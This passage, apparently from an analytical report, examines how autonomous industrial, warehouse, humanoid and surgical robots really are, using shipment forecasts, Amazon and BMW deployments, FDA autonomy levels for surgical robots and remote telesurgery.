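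The three best-known makers have different customers. *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) reports that research and education brought in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Another 17.4% came from commercial uses such as demonstrations, leaving 9% for everything else, including industry. These are shares of revenue, so they don't show how many robots each group bought.

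AgiBot sells to a wider range of customers. Its small X series is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for performances, while its G series works on production lines for electronics and car parts. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026, according to IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

UBTECH has concentrated on car and electronics factories, but IT Home attributes its recent growth partly to a new line of lifelike robots for reception desks, guided tours and exhibitions. Judging by UBTECH's share of Counterpoint's totals, its shipments rose from about 1,000 in the first half of 2026 to about 3,200 in the third quarter alone. Counterpoint describes humanoids in manufacturing and warehouses as still at the proof-of-concept stage.

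### Forecasts and actual sales

In its last forecast, the IFR expected 575,000 industrial robot installations in 2025, according to Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026* (2026). That was about 4% fewer than the actual number. The IFR now expects 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

24 Chasa reports that China made 794,781 industrial robots in the first nine months of 2026, more than the IFR expects to be installed worldwide in the whole year. The Chinese statistics almost certainly include machines that the IFR leaves out, so they can't show whether installations are in line with the IFR's forecast. Still, they show Chinese output growing by 29%, while the IFR forecasts 9% growth in worldwide installations.

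Forecasts for humanoids vary more widely. Counterpoint predicted more than 50,000 shipments in 2026, TechNode reported a forecast of 60,000, and Kitson cites a Bank of America estimate of about 90,000. Counterpoint counted just over 38,000 shipments in the first nine months, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter. Reaching its forecast would take about 12,000 more in the final quarter, which looks easy. Reaching 60,000 would take about 22,000, and reaching 90,000 would take about 52,000, more than in the previous nine months.

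The highest forecast looks less far-fetched when compared with another count. According to World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026), a Chinese industry report put China's shipments in the first half of 2026 at more than 40,000. That is almost twice Counterpoint's figure for the whole world. A forecast can be judged fairly only against a count that uses the same definition.

Predictions for 2030 depend on very fast growth continuing. IDC expects more than 510,000 humanoids to ship that year, which would require shipments to grow by nearly 95% a year from 18,000 in 2025 (18,000 × 1.95⁵ ≈ 508,000). At 50% a year, shipments would reach about 137,000. Bank of America estimates 1.2 million for 2030.

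It is also unclear how much of today's demand will last. Chinese regulators have slowed stock-market listings of humanoid makers while they examine whether revenue from state-backed projects reflects real commercial demand, according to *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*, a Reuters report in The Standard. If much of that revenue does not, sales could drop when the projects end, and robots already delivered could sit unused while still counting as shipments.

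## Robots in factories and warehouses: what observed deployments show about autonomy

Reports from factories and warehouses give a better idea than shipment figures of what robots do there and how much of it they do without human help. A shipped robot may be welding car bodies, recording training data or standing unused in a storeroom.

The ordinary factory robot is still a fenced arm that repeats a fixed program with almost no autonomy. Factories can use AI alongside such arms without having it control them. Torka's *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*, a company press release, describes a body shop in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where automated transport robots bring almost all the material to the line. The plant also uses AI to inspect cars by sight and sound. This system sends its findings to workers' smart devices, according to Torka's *BMW Group advances the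 use of Physical AI in production*, so a person still decides what to do about a fault. The Robot Report's *BMW Group deploys Figure 03 humanoid after tests with previous version* (2026) notes that a four-legged robot called Spot makes routine inspection rounds at a BMW plant near Birmingham, England.

### Who decides in an Amazon warehouse

Amazon runs more than a million warehouse robots, more than any other organisation, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). Many are low, wheeled machines that slide under a shelving unit, lift it and carry it to a worker. Two of these models, Hercules and Titan, navigate by reading floor markers. Amazon says that Hercules makes some decisions about its movements independently but follows overall direction from central planning software. Another Amazon article says that a central controller assigns each marker-following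 robot its path. Only authorised specialists may enter the areas where these robots work. Hercules also has a camera that helps it distinguish people from shelves and other robots.

*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, models the warehouse floor as a network of locations. At each step, a robot can only move forward one or more locations, turn by 90 or 180 degrees, load or unload, or wait. A central coordinator assigns the tasks.

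The paper mainly presents AI models that predict how the whole fleet will move. The researchers tested them on seven warehouse floors that were not in the training data. The best model, forecasting 60 seconds ahead, was off by 3.4% in estimating the share of time robots lose to congestion. Amazon says DeepFleet has cut the fleet's travel time by 10%, according to Infobae. But the paper tests predictions, and the researchers describe uses beyond simulation as a hope. Even if the saving is real, better traffic control makes the central software more capable and leaves each robot as dependent on it as before.

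A newer robot, Proteus, is more autonomous. It carries carts of packages to the loading dock without a fence or floor markers. It locates itself on a digital map, plans its own path and stops when something comes too close. The warehouse software still determines which cart it fetches and when. Proteus therefore belongs at the goal-setting level of the ladder, although the goal usually comes from a program rather than a person.

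Proteus also relies on human work that a count of interventions would not include. Amazon employs "floor monitors" who clear away objects and spilled liquids before a robot reaches them, and technicians take each Proteus apart every 13 weeks to clean its cameras and sensors. The next version is meant to accept instructions in everyday language and work out the priority, route and timing itself. It was still in laboratory tests in June 2026, according to FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*, and Amazon expects to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027. If it works as described, the robot will decide which job to do first, a decision the warehouse software makes today.

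Amazon's robot arms handle objects that arrive in no particular order or position, which a fixed program could not do, but they do not decide where a package goes. Robin lifts packages from a conveyor belt and sets damaged ones aside. Cardinal picks one package out of a pile, reads the label and places it in the right cart. Sparrow uses AI to recognise individual products. Infobae reports that Amazon expects to more than double its number of robot arms in 2026.

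### A robot with a published failure rate

In *Stow*, Amazon engineers Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) report unusually detailed results for a robot that packs goods into fabric shelving units, whose bins have elastic bands across the front. People do this job more than 14 billion times a year.

A person checks each item, rejects those the robot cannot handle, such as liquids, and puts the rest on a conveyor. One person can feed three robots. Cameras scan the bins, and a trained program estimates how much room the robot could make in each. The robot has up to 32 items waiting and up to 52 bins to choose from. It decides which item goes in which bin, and whether to insert it directly or first push the bin's contents aside with a thin metal plank.

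The planning software looks for the attempt with the highest expected stowing rate:

p × (N + 1)/(T + t₁) + (1 − p) × N/(T + t₀)

Here N is the number of items stowed so far, T is the time taken so far, and p is the estimated probability that the attempt succeeds. The predicted times for a successful and a failed attempt are t₁ and t₀. The formula has no separate penalty for dropping an item, even though a person has to pick it up. Engineers also limit the choice with fixed rules, such as a ban on placing heavy items high up.

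In the version that Hudson and colleagues evaluated most thoroughly, the software ranked the types of movement by how often they had worked before. A later version learned to estimate p for each item and bin. In a separate test, this raised the rate from about 308 to 326 items an hour.

In a working warehouse, human observers checked the outcomes of 100,000 attempts by a robot to insert an item. The robot succeeded in 85.9% of them. In another 9.3% it failed but kept hold of the item, so the system could try again later. The remaining 4.8% were defects, mostly items that fell on the floor.

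The robots stowed 224 items an hour in March 2025, while people on the same floor stowed 243. With an 85.9% success rate, a robot makes about 261 attempts an hour (224 ÷ 0.859) and causes nearly 13 defects, or one about every five minutes. The rate of human intervention may be lower, because the robot can keep working while somebody picks up a dropped item, or higher, because the defect count leaves out jams and restarts. Although the robot senses, plans and acts by itself thousands of times a day, it still needs people nearby.

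Some of the defects result from the engineers' decision to let the robot continue when it detects that the elastic bands are still partly in the way. They chose this because 60% of those attempts succeed and stopping would save little time. Hudson and colleagues write that this has to change as they deploy more of the robots.

Robots have improved a lot at this kind of work. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) reports that the best robot in a 2015 contest for research teams handled about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time, whereas a person could handle about 400 an hour. The stowing robot almost matches human speed, but it does a different task, with hardware designed for that task alone.

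### Figure 02 at BMW

One of the best-documented humanoid deployments took place in the Spartanburg body shop in 2025. The robot, Figure 02, took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where conventional arms welded them together. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the maker's own account, reports that the robot ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded 90,000 parts and helped build 30,000 cars. Torka gives the same totals on behalf of BMW.

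The robot loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, an average of 72 an hour. At three parts per cycle, it completed 24 cycles an hour, or one every 150 seconds. The required cycle time was 84 seconds, at which a robot working without a break would load about 129 parts an hour.

This doesn't necessarily mean the robot was too slow. At three parts per car, 30,000 cars need exactly 90,000 parts, so the robot probably loaded one set for each car and may have spent much of its time waiting for the next. Frequent stoppages or slow work in the first few months would produce the same average.

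The running time was also shorter than the 11-month deployment. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or 25 working weeks, which agrees with the six months of daily running that Figure AI reports.

Figure AI set the robot three targets, which Assembly Magazine also lists. Besides the cycle time, Figure AI wanted the robot to load all three parts correctly, within a tolerance of 5 millimetres, in more than 99% of cycles per shift. It also wanted zero interventions per shift, counting each time a person had to pause or reset the robot. Figure AI did not publish its results for accuracy or interventions.

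The number of interventions matters most for judging autonomy, and it is missing. The robot could average 72 parts an hour whether a person stepped in once a month or several times an hour. High accuracy would not show that it worked without help either. In a ten-hour shift at the average speed, the robot could get two of its 240 cycles wrong and still meet the accuracy target, but if a person had to reset it each time, it would miss the target of zero interventions.

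Figure AI is more open about hardware. It says the forearm was the part that failed most often and explains how it redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model, but it describes the total number of hardware failures only as "minimal".

### The dispute over the BMW trial

In February 2025, before the robot began production work, Figure AI's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that the company had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. BMW's spokesperson contradicted this, as Del Rey reported in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI exaggerating...* (2025). Only one Figure robot worked in the plant at any given time. It practised a limited task outside production hours until some time in March, then did the same task during production.

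At the end of March, Adcock posted a video that he said showed autonomous robots in production. In it, one robot loaded parts while a second stood idle. Adcock also publicly threatened to sue a publication over its reporting. Temkin (2025) reports in *Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions onstage* that, at a conference in June 2025, he gave no specifics when asked whether the BMW project was a pilot or had commercial value.

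BMW's later figures support Figure AI's claim that the robot did months of real production work, but not the February claim, because production work had not started by then.

The dispute was about the number of robots and the range of their work, so it did not settle how much human help they needed. After an earlier trial at the plant, BMW Group published a statement in which Adcock said that Figure 02 could perform complex tasks "fully autonomously". A maker can honestly use that phrase for a robot that senses, plans and moves by itself during a task, even if a technician has to reset it twice a day, so the phrase does not necessarily mean that the robot needs no human help.

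### Other humanoids on the factory floor

The table compares Figure 02 with three other deployments. The details come from BMW, Figure AI, Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* and *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting.

| Robot and site | Task | Number of robots | Working time | Human help and protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
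| Figure 02, BMW Spartanburg | Loading sheet metal for welding | One at a time | 1,250 hours in 2025 | Target of zero interventions per shift, result unpublished |
| Figure 03, BMW Spartanburg | Sorting parts onto a trolley | Two, taking turns | 4–5 hours per charge, from June 2026 | Safety experts advise on clearances; no intervention figures |
| AEON, BMW Leipzig | Battery assembly and component manufacturing | Not stated | First test in December 2025, pilot planned from summer 2026 | Not stated |
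| Digit, Schaeffler, South Carolina | Carrying 25-pound baskets from a press to a conveyor | Undisclosed | Two four-hour shifts | Engineers configure each task; a barrier keeps people away |

Figure 03 has a harder job than its predecessor. Parts arrive jumbled in large containers, and the robot has to grasp them with both hands, shift its feet to keep balance and put each part in the correct slot. It uses Helix 02, the layered system that turns images and instructions into movements. A fixed list of motions would not be reliable for this job, as Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* points out. But Figure AI calls the work a "first demonstration" and does not report the robot's hours, its speed or the number of interventions. BMW told Automotive Logistics that it was still validating the application and had no target number of robots to announce.

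Digit, a humanlike robot made by Agility Robotics, works at a factory of the car-parts maker Schaeffler. Agility's engineers map the site in advance and specify what kind of object the robot carries and where it picks up and puts down each one. The robot then handles the walking and lifting. It cannot detect people nearby, so a plexiglass barrier protects them, as a barrier would around a conventional welding arm. Agility planned to add this detection the following year.

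Digit is also closer to ordinary use than the BMW robots. It took over the job of a worker who moved to a supervisory position, and Schaeffler plans to deploy hundreds by 2030. Agility puts the cost at $10 to $25 an hour, compared with $20 for an entry-level worker at the factory.

Hexagon, the company behind the survey on robot anxiety, makes AEON, a wheeled robot that can carry different hands, grippers or scanning tools. BMW tests such robots first in the manufacturer's laboratory and then briefly in a plant, before a pilot begins. A company that announces a "deployment" may therefore have only tested its robots briefly in a plant.

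Other humanoids have reached workplaces. Digit has worked at the warehouse operator GXO Logistics, and AgiBot's G2 robots work on tablet production lines at the Chinese company Longcheer, according to The Robot Report. Mercedes-Benz has tested a humanoid called Apollo on repetitive tasks in Berlin, according to Robophilosophy's *BMW Deploys Figure 03 in Spartanburg*. A robot's presence on a production line does not show how often somebody has to help it.

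*Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* cites a McKinsey consultant's estimate that only about 200 humanoids were working in factories worldwide. That is far fewer than the roughly 2,800 that Counterpoint says makers shipped for manufacturing in the first half of 2026. The estimate may be older than Counterpoint's count or may exclude trials, and many of the shipped robots may still be in testing.

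### How much teleoperation?

In September 2026 the IFR stated that most current uses of humanoids "remain specialized and often require human teleoperation". The factory deployments are specialized, since each robot has one or two narrow tasks. It is harder to tell from the statement how often factory humanoids are teleoperated, because the IFR gave no percentage and was describing humanoids in all kinds of work. As the robot industry's federation, the IFR has little reason to exaggerate how much help robots need, although some of its members sell conventional machines that compete with humanoids.

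This statement is also in some tension with the IFR's definition, which counts a robot as a humanoid only if it operates autonomously in an environment designed for people, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Taken literally, the definition would exclude a robot that a person steers all the time, but it might include one that balances and walks by itself while a person guides its hands.

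Some of the teleoperation is deliberate. Many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies that use them to generate training data, often by steering them through a task. Such a robot can spend all day under human control without having failed at anything, so the IFR's statement cannot be used to work out how often people have to intervene when robots load parts or carry baskets.

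Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of robots in their plants. With so few, a company can afford to station an engineer beside each one during the trial. Doing the same for hundreds of robots would be expensive, and the results of a closely watched trial may not carry over to a factory where one person looks after twenty.

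Public demonstrations have made people suspicious of claims about autonomy. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Tesla's Optimus humanoids were apparently remote-controlled at a 2024 drinks event, and that Tesla had not advertised this. The event is poor evidence about Optimus in Tesla's factories, where the task and the amount of human help could be quite different.

Figure AI met with similar suspicion in May 2026, when it streamed its humanoids sorting packages for several days. After 24 hours they had sorted more than 28,000 packages, without a failure according to Adcock, TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reported. In a ten-hour contest during the stream, a person sorted 12,924 packages and the robots 12,732, ForkLog reported. IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026) describes how many viewers commented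 that people must be steering the robots, and how Adcock publicly responded.

The viewers' suspicion is not evidence of teleoperation. A long livestream is better evidence of endurance than a short, edited film because viewers can see pauses and mistakes as they happen. The livestream cannot rule out an off-camera operator, but an independent observer with access to the control room and the robots' logs could do so.

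### What a company's report can establish

A company case report can show that a robot did a job in a real workplace, especially if the customer confirms it. BMW and Figure AI give the same totals for hours and parts, which makes those totals more credible, although both companies may have taken them from the same log. A case report can also reveal practical weaknesses, such as the forearm that kept failing.

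Companies choose which projects to publicise, however, and tend to do so early, so a count of deployments based on press releases can include prototypes. Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a robot with several arms for sorting packages, in October 2025 and halted the project within six months. Amazon later confirmed that Blue Jay was a prototype, which its first announcements had not made clear, according to TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project*.

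Amazon's own engineers wrote the stowing study, but it is more informative than most company reports because observers classified every attempt and the engineers published the failures. The engineers compared the robot's speed with that of people but did not give a human defect rate, so it is unclear how much extra cleanup the robot causes. Because the study is about dropped goods, it also cannot settle whether robots make the work safer. Amazon claims they do, and unions dispute this with injury records.

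Even a perfect record in a small trial is compatible with frequent interventions in a large deployment. Suppose Figure 02 had completed all 125 shifts without an intervention. If every shift carried the same independent risk q of needing one, the chance of such a record would be (1 − q)¹²⁵, which stays above 5% as long as q is below about 2.4%. The true rate could therefore still be as high as one shift in 42. At that rate, a factory with 200 such robots would need an average of nearly five interventions per shift.

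## Robots in hospitals and care: what clearance records and clinical use show about autonomy

Makers of factory robots can decide what to publish about them, but a company that wants to sell a surgical robot in the United States must first describe it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA regulates medical devices and publishes documents on those it allows onto the market. These documents are a good source on what a robot can do by itself, but they can't show how surgeons later use it, because companies submit them before sales begin.

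### The surgical robots cleared up to 2023

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) counted robots by level of autonomy, using FDA decisions made between January 2015 and December 2023 and entries from a database of device identifiers. One researcher screened 37,981 records, and the team reviewed 6,445 documents in full. Of these, 1,620 concerned surgical robots. Many covered different versions of the same machine, so the final count was 49 robots.

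Lee and colleagues then placed each robot on a scale from 0 to 5, according to the most autonomous thing it can do.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | There is no robot | Everything | Not counted |
| 1, robot assistance | Moves only as the surgeon moves it, but may steady or restrict the motion | Controls every movement continuously | 42 |
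| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | Chooses the task and supplies the settings | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes plans for the individual patient and carries one out | Selects or revises the plan | 3 |
| 4, high-level autonomy | Selects the best plan, carries it out and makes small changes | Approves the plan and supervises | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | Plans and operates without prior approval | May step in but doesn't have to | 0 |

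Each of the three Level 3 robots does one narrow task: milling bone for joint implants, positioning the needle for prostate biopsies, or extracting hair follicles for transplants. The FDA first cleared two of them in 2011 and the third in 2015, and it cleared no new Level 3 robot in the following eight years. This is weak evidence that the most autonomous robots did not advance, because Lee and colleagues grouped each robot with its later versions, which may do more than the original. Level 2 grew somewhat, with two new robots in 2017 and one in 2023.

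Few of the robots used machine learning. Two companies had declared it to the FDA, for jobs such as controlling the camera and matching the patient's position to a scan. The makers of three more robots mentioned machine learning on their websites, but the FDA summaries did not. Lee and colleagues did not investigate the discrepancy. For five of the seven robots at Levels 2 and 3, the makers had neither declared nor advertised machine learning. The autonomy of these five apparently comes from conventional programming, so a surgical robot can be fairly autonomous without machine learning, and it can also use machine learning and remain at Level 1.

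Lee and colleagues found clinical test data in the FDA files of only 19 of the 49 robots. The share with such data rose with autonomy, from 13 of the 42 robots at Level 1 to three of the four at Level 2 and all three at Level 3. Robots without such data in their files may still have been tested in later trials.

The count covers designs, so a robot used in thousands of operating theatres counts as much as one used in a dozen. Level 1 robots, with which the surgeon makes every movement, are 86% of the designs but are probably used in a larger share of robotic operations. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026) describes the da Vinci, a Level 1 robot, as the dominant system in chest surgery. It repeats Lee and colleagues' percentages but says the Level 3 robots perform tasks such as suturing, which none of the three does. Lee and colleagues left out machines that treat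 patients with radiation or focused ultrasound, since these need no incision. Some of those machines carry out a treatment plan without anyone operating the controls.

Lee and colleagues' count seems to be the most recent. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, still relies on it and reports that no robot at Level 4 or 5 is in clinical use. The review also found no human trials of surgery by robots trained through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

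Since December 2023, the FDA has cleared more robots at the lower levels of autonomy. In February 2024 it authorised MIRA, a miniature robot for colon surgery, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA files. MIRA's small size is new, but it is no more autonomous than earlier robots because the surgeon teleoperates it from a console. HYDROS, a prostate robot cleared six months later, is a bigger change because its software can suggest part of the surgical plan.

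### Who moves the instrument in three cleared robots

The da Vinci's console shows the surgeon a three-dimensional image from a camera inside the patient. When the surgeon moves the hand controls, a computer passes the movement on to instruments held by mechanical arms at the operating table. Robots of this kind can filter out a trembling hand, but they don't begin a cut or choose where it goes. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that Intuitive, the da Vinci's maker, credits its latest model with more than 10,000 times the computing power of an earlier one. The surgeon still controls the camera and the instruments on the latest model.

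The AquaBeam, made by Procept BioRobotics, removes tissue from an enlarged prostate with a jet of salt water. Innolitics' *AQUABEAM System* reproduces the FDA's description of the procedure, which begins with the surgeon inserting the handpiece through the urethra. Using a live ultrasound image of the prostate, the surgeon marks the anatomy on the screen and sets the angles and depth of the cut. The planning computer sends the plan to the console, and the surgeon presses a foot pedal to start the jet. Motors then turn the nozzle and move it lengthwise until it has covered the planned area. The surgeon watches the progress and can raise or lower the pump's power.

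Before the FDA authorised the AquaBeam in 2017, Procept tested it on potatoes, on animals and in a randomised trial with 181 men. Six months after treatment, the men's average symptom score had fallen from 22.9 to 5.9 with the AquaBeam and from 22.2 to 6.8 with the standard operation. Complications that counted towards the trial's safety measure affected 25% of the men treated with the AquaBeam and 40% of those who had the standard operation. The trial is good evidence for the treatment as a whole, but it can't show what automation contributed, because the two operations differ in how they cut as well as in whether a surgeon or a machine moves the tool.

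The TSolution One, made by Think Surgical, prepares bone for hip and knee implants. Its software drafts a plan for the patient's anatomy, and the surgeon reviews it. In the operating theatre, the surgeon registers the patient, which matches the real bone to the bone in the plan. The robot then mills the bone by itself while the surgeon watches the cutter and a monitor, ready to step in.

Registration is a calculation that converts each point in the plan, x, into a position in the operating theatre:

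position = R × x + t

R is a rotation and t is a shift. If the rotation is wrong by one degree, a point 100 millimetres from the centre of rotation ends up about 1.7 millimetres out of place. The robot can follow its plan perfectly and still cut in the wrong spot. The surgeon therefore has to check the registration before milling starts, because a misplaced cut can still look smooth and steady.

### Dental implant robots

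Dentists have robots at both Level 1 and Level 2, so the difference is easy to see. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (Jorba‐Garcia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares ten systems, including two research prototypes and one that its maker expects to launch in 2027. All ten start from a digital plan of where the implant should go.

With Yomi, a Level 1 robot, the dentist holds the drill throughout. A second mechanical arm, attached to a splint on the patient's teeth, tracks the jaw, and the robot keeps the drill on the planned line. With a "semi-active" Level 2 robot such as Remebot, the dentist positions the arm in the patient's mouth, and the robot then drills. Once the dentist has defined the path into and out of the mouth, Yakebot moves in and prepares the hole by itself under supervision.

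Of these systems, only Yomi is on the American market. The four approved Level 2 robots all have approval in China, and Yakebot also has it in the European Union. A count based on FDA records, such as Lee and colleagues', can therefore miss robots that are more autonomous than their American counterparts.

Jorba-Garcia and colleagues report thousands of documented cases and dozens of clinical trials of dental implant robots, which placed implants unusually close to their planned positions. They also write that these robots are far from mainstream practice. This kind of accuracy measures how well a robot carries out a plan, so an accurate robot will drill too close to a nerve if the dentist planned the implant there.

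### Why the same robot gets different levels

Most scales of surgical autonomy run from 0 to 5 and are based on one that Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017, but researchers apply them differently. Pescio, Marzola and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, put most commercial systems at Level 0, which presumably includes the da Vinci. Lee and colleagues put the da Vinci at Level 1 because they reserve Level 0 for operations without a robot. Both groups agree that the surgeon makes every movement, so they disagree only about the label.

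Researchers disagree more seriously about the top of the scale. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, argue that Level 4 is already routine. Their main example is laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon chooses the settings and positions the eye, and the laser then makes a programmed sequence of cuts. They also put bone-milling robots at Level 4, whereas Lee and colleagues put one such robot, the TSolution One, at Level 3. They consider pacemakers effectively Level 5, because the devices sense, decide and act for years without a doctor.

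| Machine | Who decides what to do | Who carries it out | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| da Vinci | Surgeon, throughout the operation | Surgeon, through the robot's arms | 1 (Lee and colleagues); probably 0 (Pescio and colleagues) |
| AquaBeam | Surgeon, before the cut | Robot | 2 (Lee and colleagues) |
| Yakebot | Dentist, before drilling | Robot | 2 (Jorba-Garcia and colleagues) |
| Eye laser | Surgeon, before the cut | Laser | 4 (Gumbs and colleagues) |
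| TSolution One | Software proposes, surgeon reviews | Robot | 3 (Lee and colleagues); 4 for bone-milling robots in general (Gumbs and colleagues) |

The AquaBeam, Yakebot and the eye laser all carry out a plan made by a person, but their autonomy levels range from 2 to 4. Gumbs and colleagues base the level mainly on whether a person's hand or the machine alters the tissue. Lee and colleagues also consider who makes the plan, and their definitions would put a laser that follows the surgeon's settings at Level 2. Gumbs and colleagues concede that the autonomy in their surgical examples is "programmed rather than learned".

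*The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, describes each automated function separately. A machine can gather information, analyse it, select a decision or carry out an action, each with more or less human supervision. An eye laser carries out nearly all of the action but selects almost nothing, while a program might recommend where to cut and leave the cutting to the surgeon. A single autonomy score could put both in the middle of the scale and hide this difference.

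When a robot carries out a fixed plan, the main dangers are that the plan is wrong, the patient has moved or the robot strays from its path. A surgeon who can see the cut and stop it quickly can deal with much of this. When software chooses the plan, the surgeon also has to judge whether the choice is right, which requires knowledge and time as well as the ability to stop the robot.

The FDA's page *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* says a robotically assisted surgical device is "not actually a robot", since it cannot operate without direct human control. This is true of the da Vinci. But the FDA also has a category for machines that prepare the thigh bone for a hip implant. Innolitics' *Orthopedic Computer Controlled Surgical System* gives the category's definition, in which robotic tools carry out surgical movements "under user supervision". The two statements are compatible if the first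 covers only robots with a surgeon's console, as the rest of the FDA page suggests. People who apply the first statement to every cleared machine will wrongly conclude that no robot in an American hospital cuts by itself.

### How a robot gets cleared

The FDA has three main routes to market for medical devices. Most surgical robots take the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. This usually requires laboratory and software tests but no trial on patients. A device with no suitable predicate can take the De Novo route, in which the FDA assesses its risk from scratch and can attach conditions. Once authorized, the device can serve as a predicate for others. The strictest route, premarket approval, is for high-risk devices and takes far more time and money.

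All the robots Lee and colleagues studied were moderate-risk devices. Forty-four came through the FDA's 510(k) pathway and five through its De Novo pathway. The FDA set the precedent for using 510(k) in 1993, when it cleared the first surgical robot, a camera holder called AESOP.

Comparing each device with an earlier one can let small changes add up until the latest version is very different from the device that went through a clinical trial. Critics call this predicate creep. Device categories can stretch too. The FDA regulates hip-milling robots under a rule for stereotaxic instruments, which the rule describes as rigid frames for positioning probes in the brain or other parts of the nervous system.

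When the FDA authorised the AquaBeam through the De Novo pathway in 2017, the surgeon marked the anatomy without AI. Its successor, HYDROS, has an optional AI feature that suggests the position of the nozzle, the boundary of the prostate and four landmarks, including where the treatment should start and end, according to the FDA (2024). The surgeon can adjust the landmarks. Procept submitted no clinical data for the HYDROS clearance and relied on tests that included simulated use and cadavers.

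In October 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared another version of HYDROS, with an updated AI model for finding the same landmarks. Nine months later the FDA (2026) cleared an expansion of the AI's automated registration and changes to the waterjet, again based on non-clinical tests. The FDA judged each version substantially equivalent to an earlier one. However, HYDROS may have moved from Level 2 to Level 3 by the reasoning of Lee and colleagues, who placed the prostate biopsy robot at Level 3 because it proposes a plan that the surgeon can change. This is uncertain because HYDROS's AI proposes only four landmarks and a boundary, which are less than a complete plan.

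There is a case for clearing such changes without a new trial. In September 2024 the FDA cleared an AquaBeam update that limits how deep a cut the surgeon can plan in certain parts of the prostate, also without new clinical data. Requiring a trial first would have delayed a change meant to make the robot safer. HYDROS also nominally keeps the surgeon in charge, since the authorisation to proceed can be given only on the surgeon's own screen.

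That safeguard depends on surgeons checking what the AI suggests. If the landmarks are right in 99 operations out of 100, a busy surgeon may stop looking closely, and cadaver tests can't show whether this happens. Hospitals could find out by recording how often surgeons move a landmark and what happens to the patients when they don't. The FDA requires training for these waterjet robots to cover how to override or stop the cutting, but it does not supervise or accredit surgeons' training, which it leaves to manufacturers, doctors and hospitals.

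Lee and colleagues think that making the surgeon responsible for every decision may be adequate for today's robots but not for more autonomous ones. Some experts expect the FDA to treat Level 4 and 5 robots as high-risk devices that need premarket approval. Premarket approval would bring more clinical evidence, but it could also shut out small companies and specialties with few patients. It would not settle whether a robot that makes its own decisions counts as practising medicine, which in the United States is more a matter for medical societies than for the FDA.

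### Operating from another hospital

On 25 October 2026 the surgeon Vipul Patel removed a 66-year-old man's prostate from 35 miles away. Patel controlled a robot called Toumai at a hospital in Minneola, Florida, from a hospital in Celebration. Hospital officials call it the first reported robotic telesurgery between two American hospitals, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin surgeon removes cancer patient's prostate from 56 km away*.

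Toumai belongs at Level 1 despite the distance, because Patel controlled the instruments as a surgeon at a da Vinci console would. Remote surgery dates back to at least 2001, when surgeons in New York operated on a patient in Strasbourg, according to Adevărul's *Premieră medicală în SUA*. In June 2025, Patel had already operated from Orlando, Florida, on a patient nearly 7,000 miles away in Luanda, Angola, the first of ten such operations between the two cities.

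Operating remotely adds a way to lose control, because the connection can fail or slow down. In an operation between London and Gibraltar earlier in 2026, the robot responded 0.06 seconds after the surgeon moved. An instrument travelling at 5 centimetres a second would be 3 millimetres behind, which a surgeon can allow for if the delay stays constant. A lost connection is worse, so in the Minneola operation a second surgeon, Marcio Moschovas, stayed with the patient, ready to take over.

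WSVN (2026) reported that Patel hopes telesurgery will bring specialists to patients who live far from them. For now, it requires two surgeons for an operation that would otherwise need one. It could still improve access if the bedside surgeon needs only enough skill to finish the operation safely or switch to a conventional one.

The Florida operation was part of a study under an investigational device exemption, which lets researchers test a device on patients but does not clear it for ordinary use. Patel acknowledges that questions about safety, effectiveness and technical performance remain open, according to NDTV's *Indian-American Doctor Performs Surgery From 56 Km Away In 1st Telerobotic Surgery*. Eleven operations are too few to answer them. Even if all eleven had gone perfectly, the true rate of serious failures could be as high as 24%, because at that rate there would still be about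 a 5% chance of eleven operations without a serious failure (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05).

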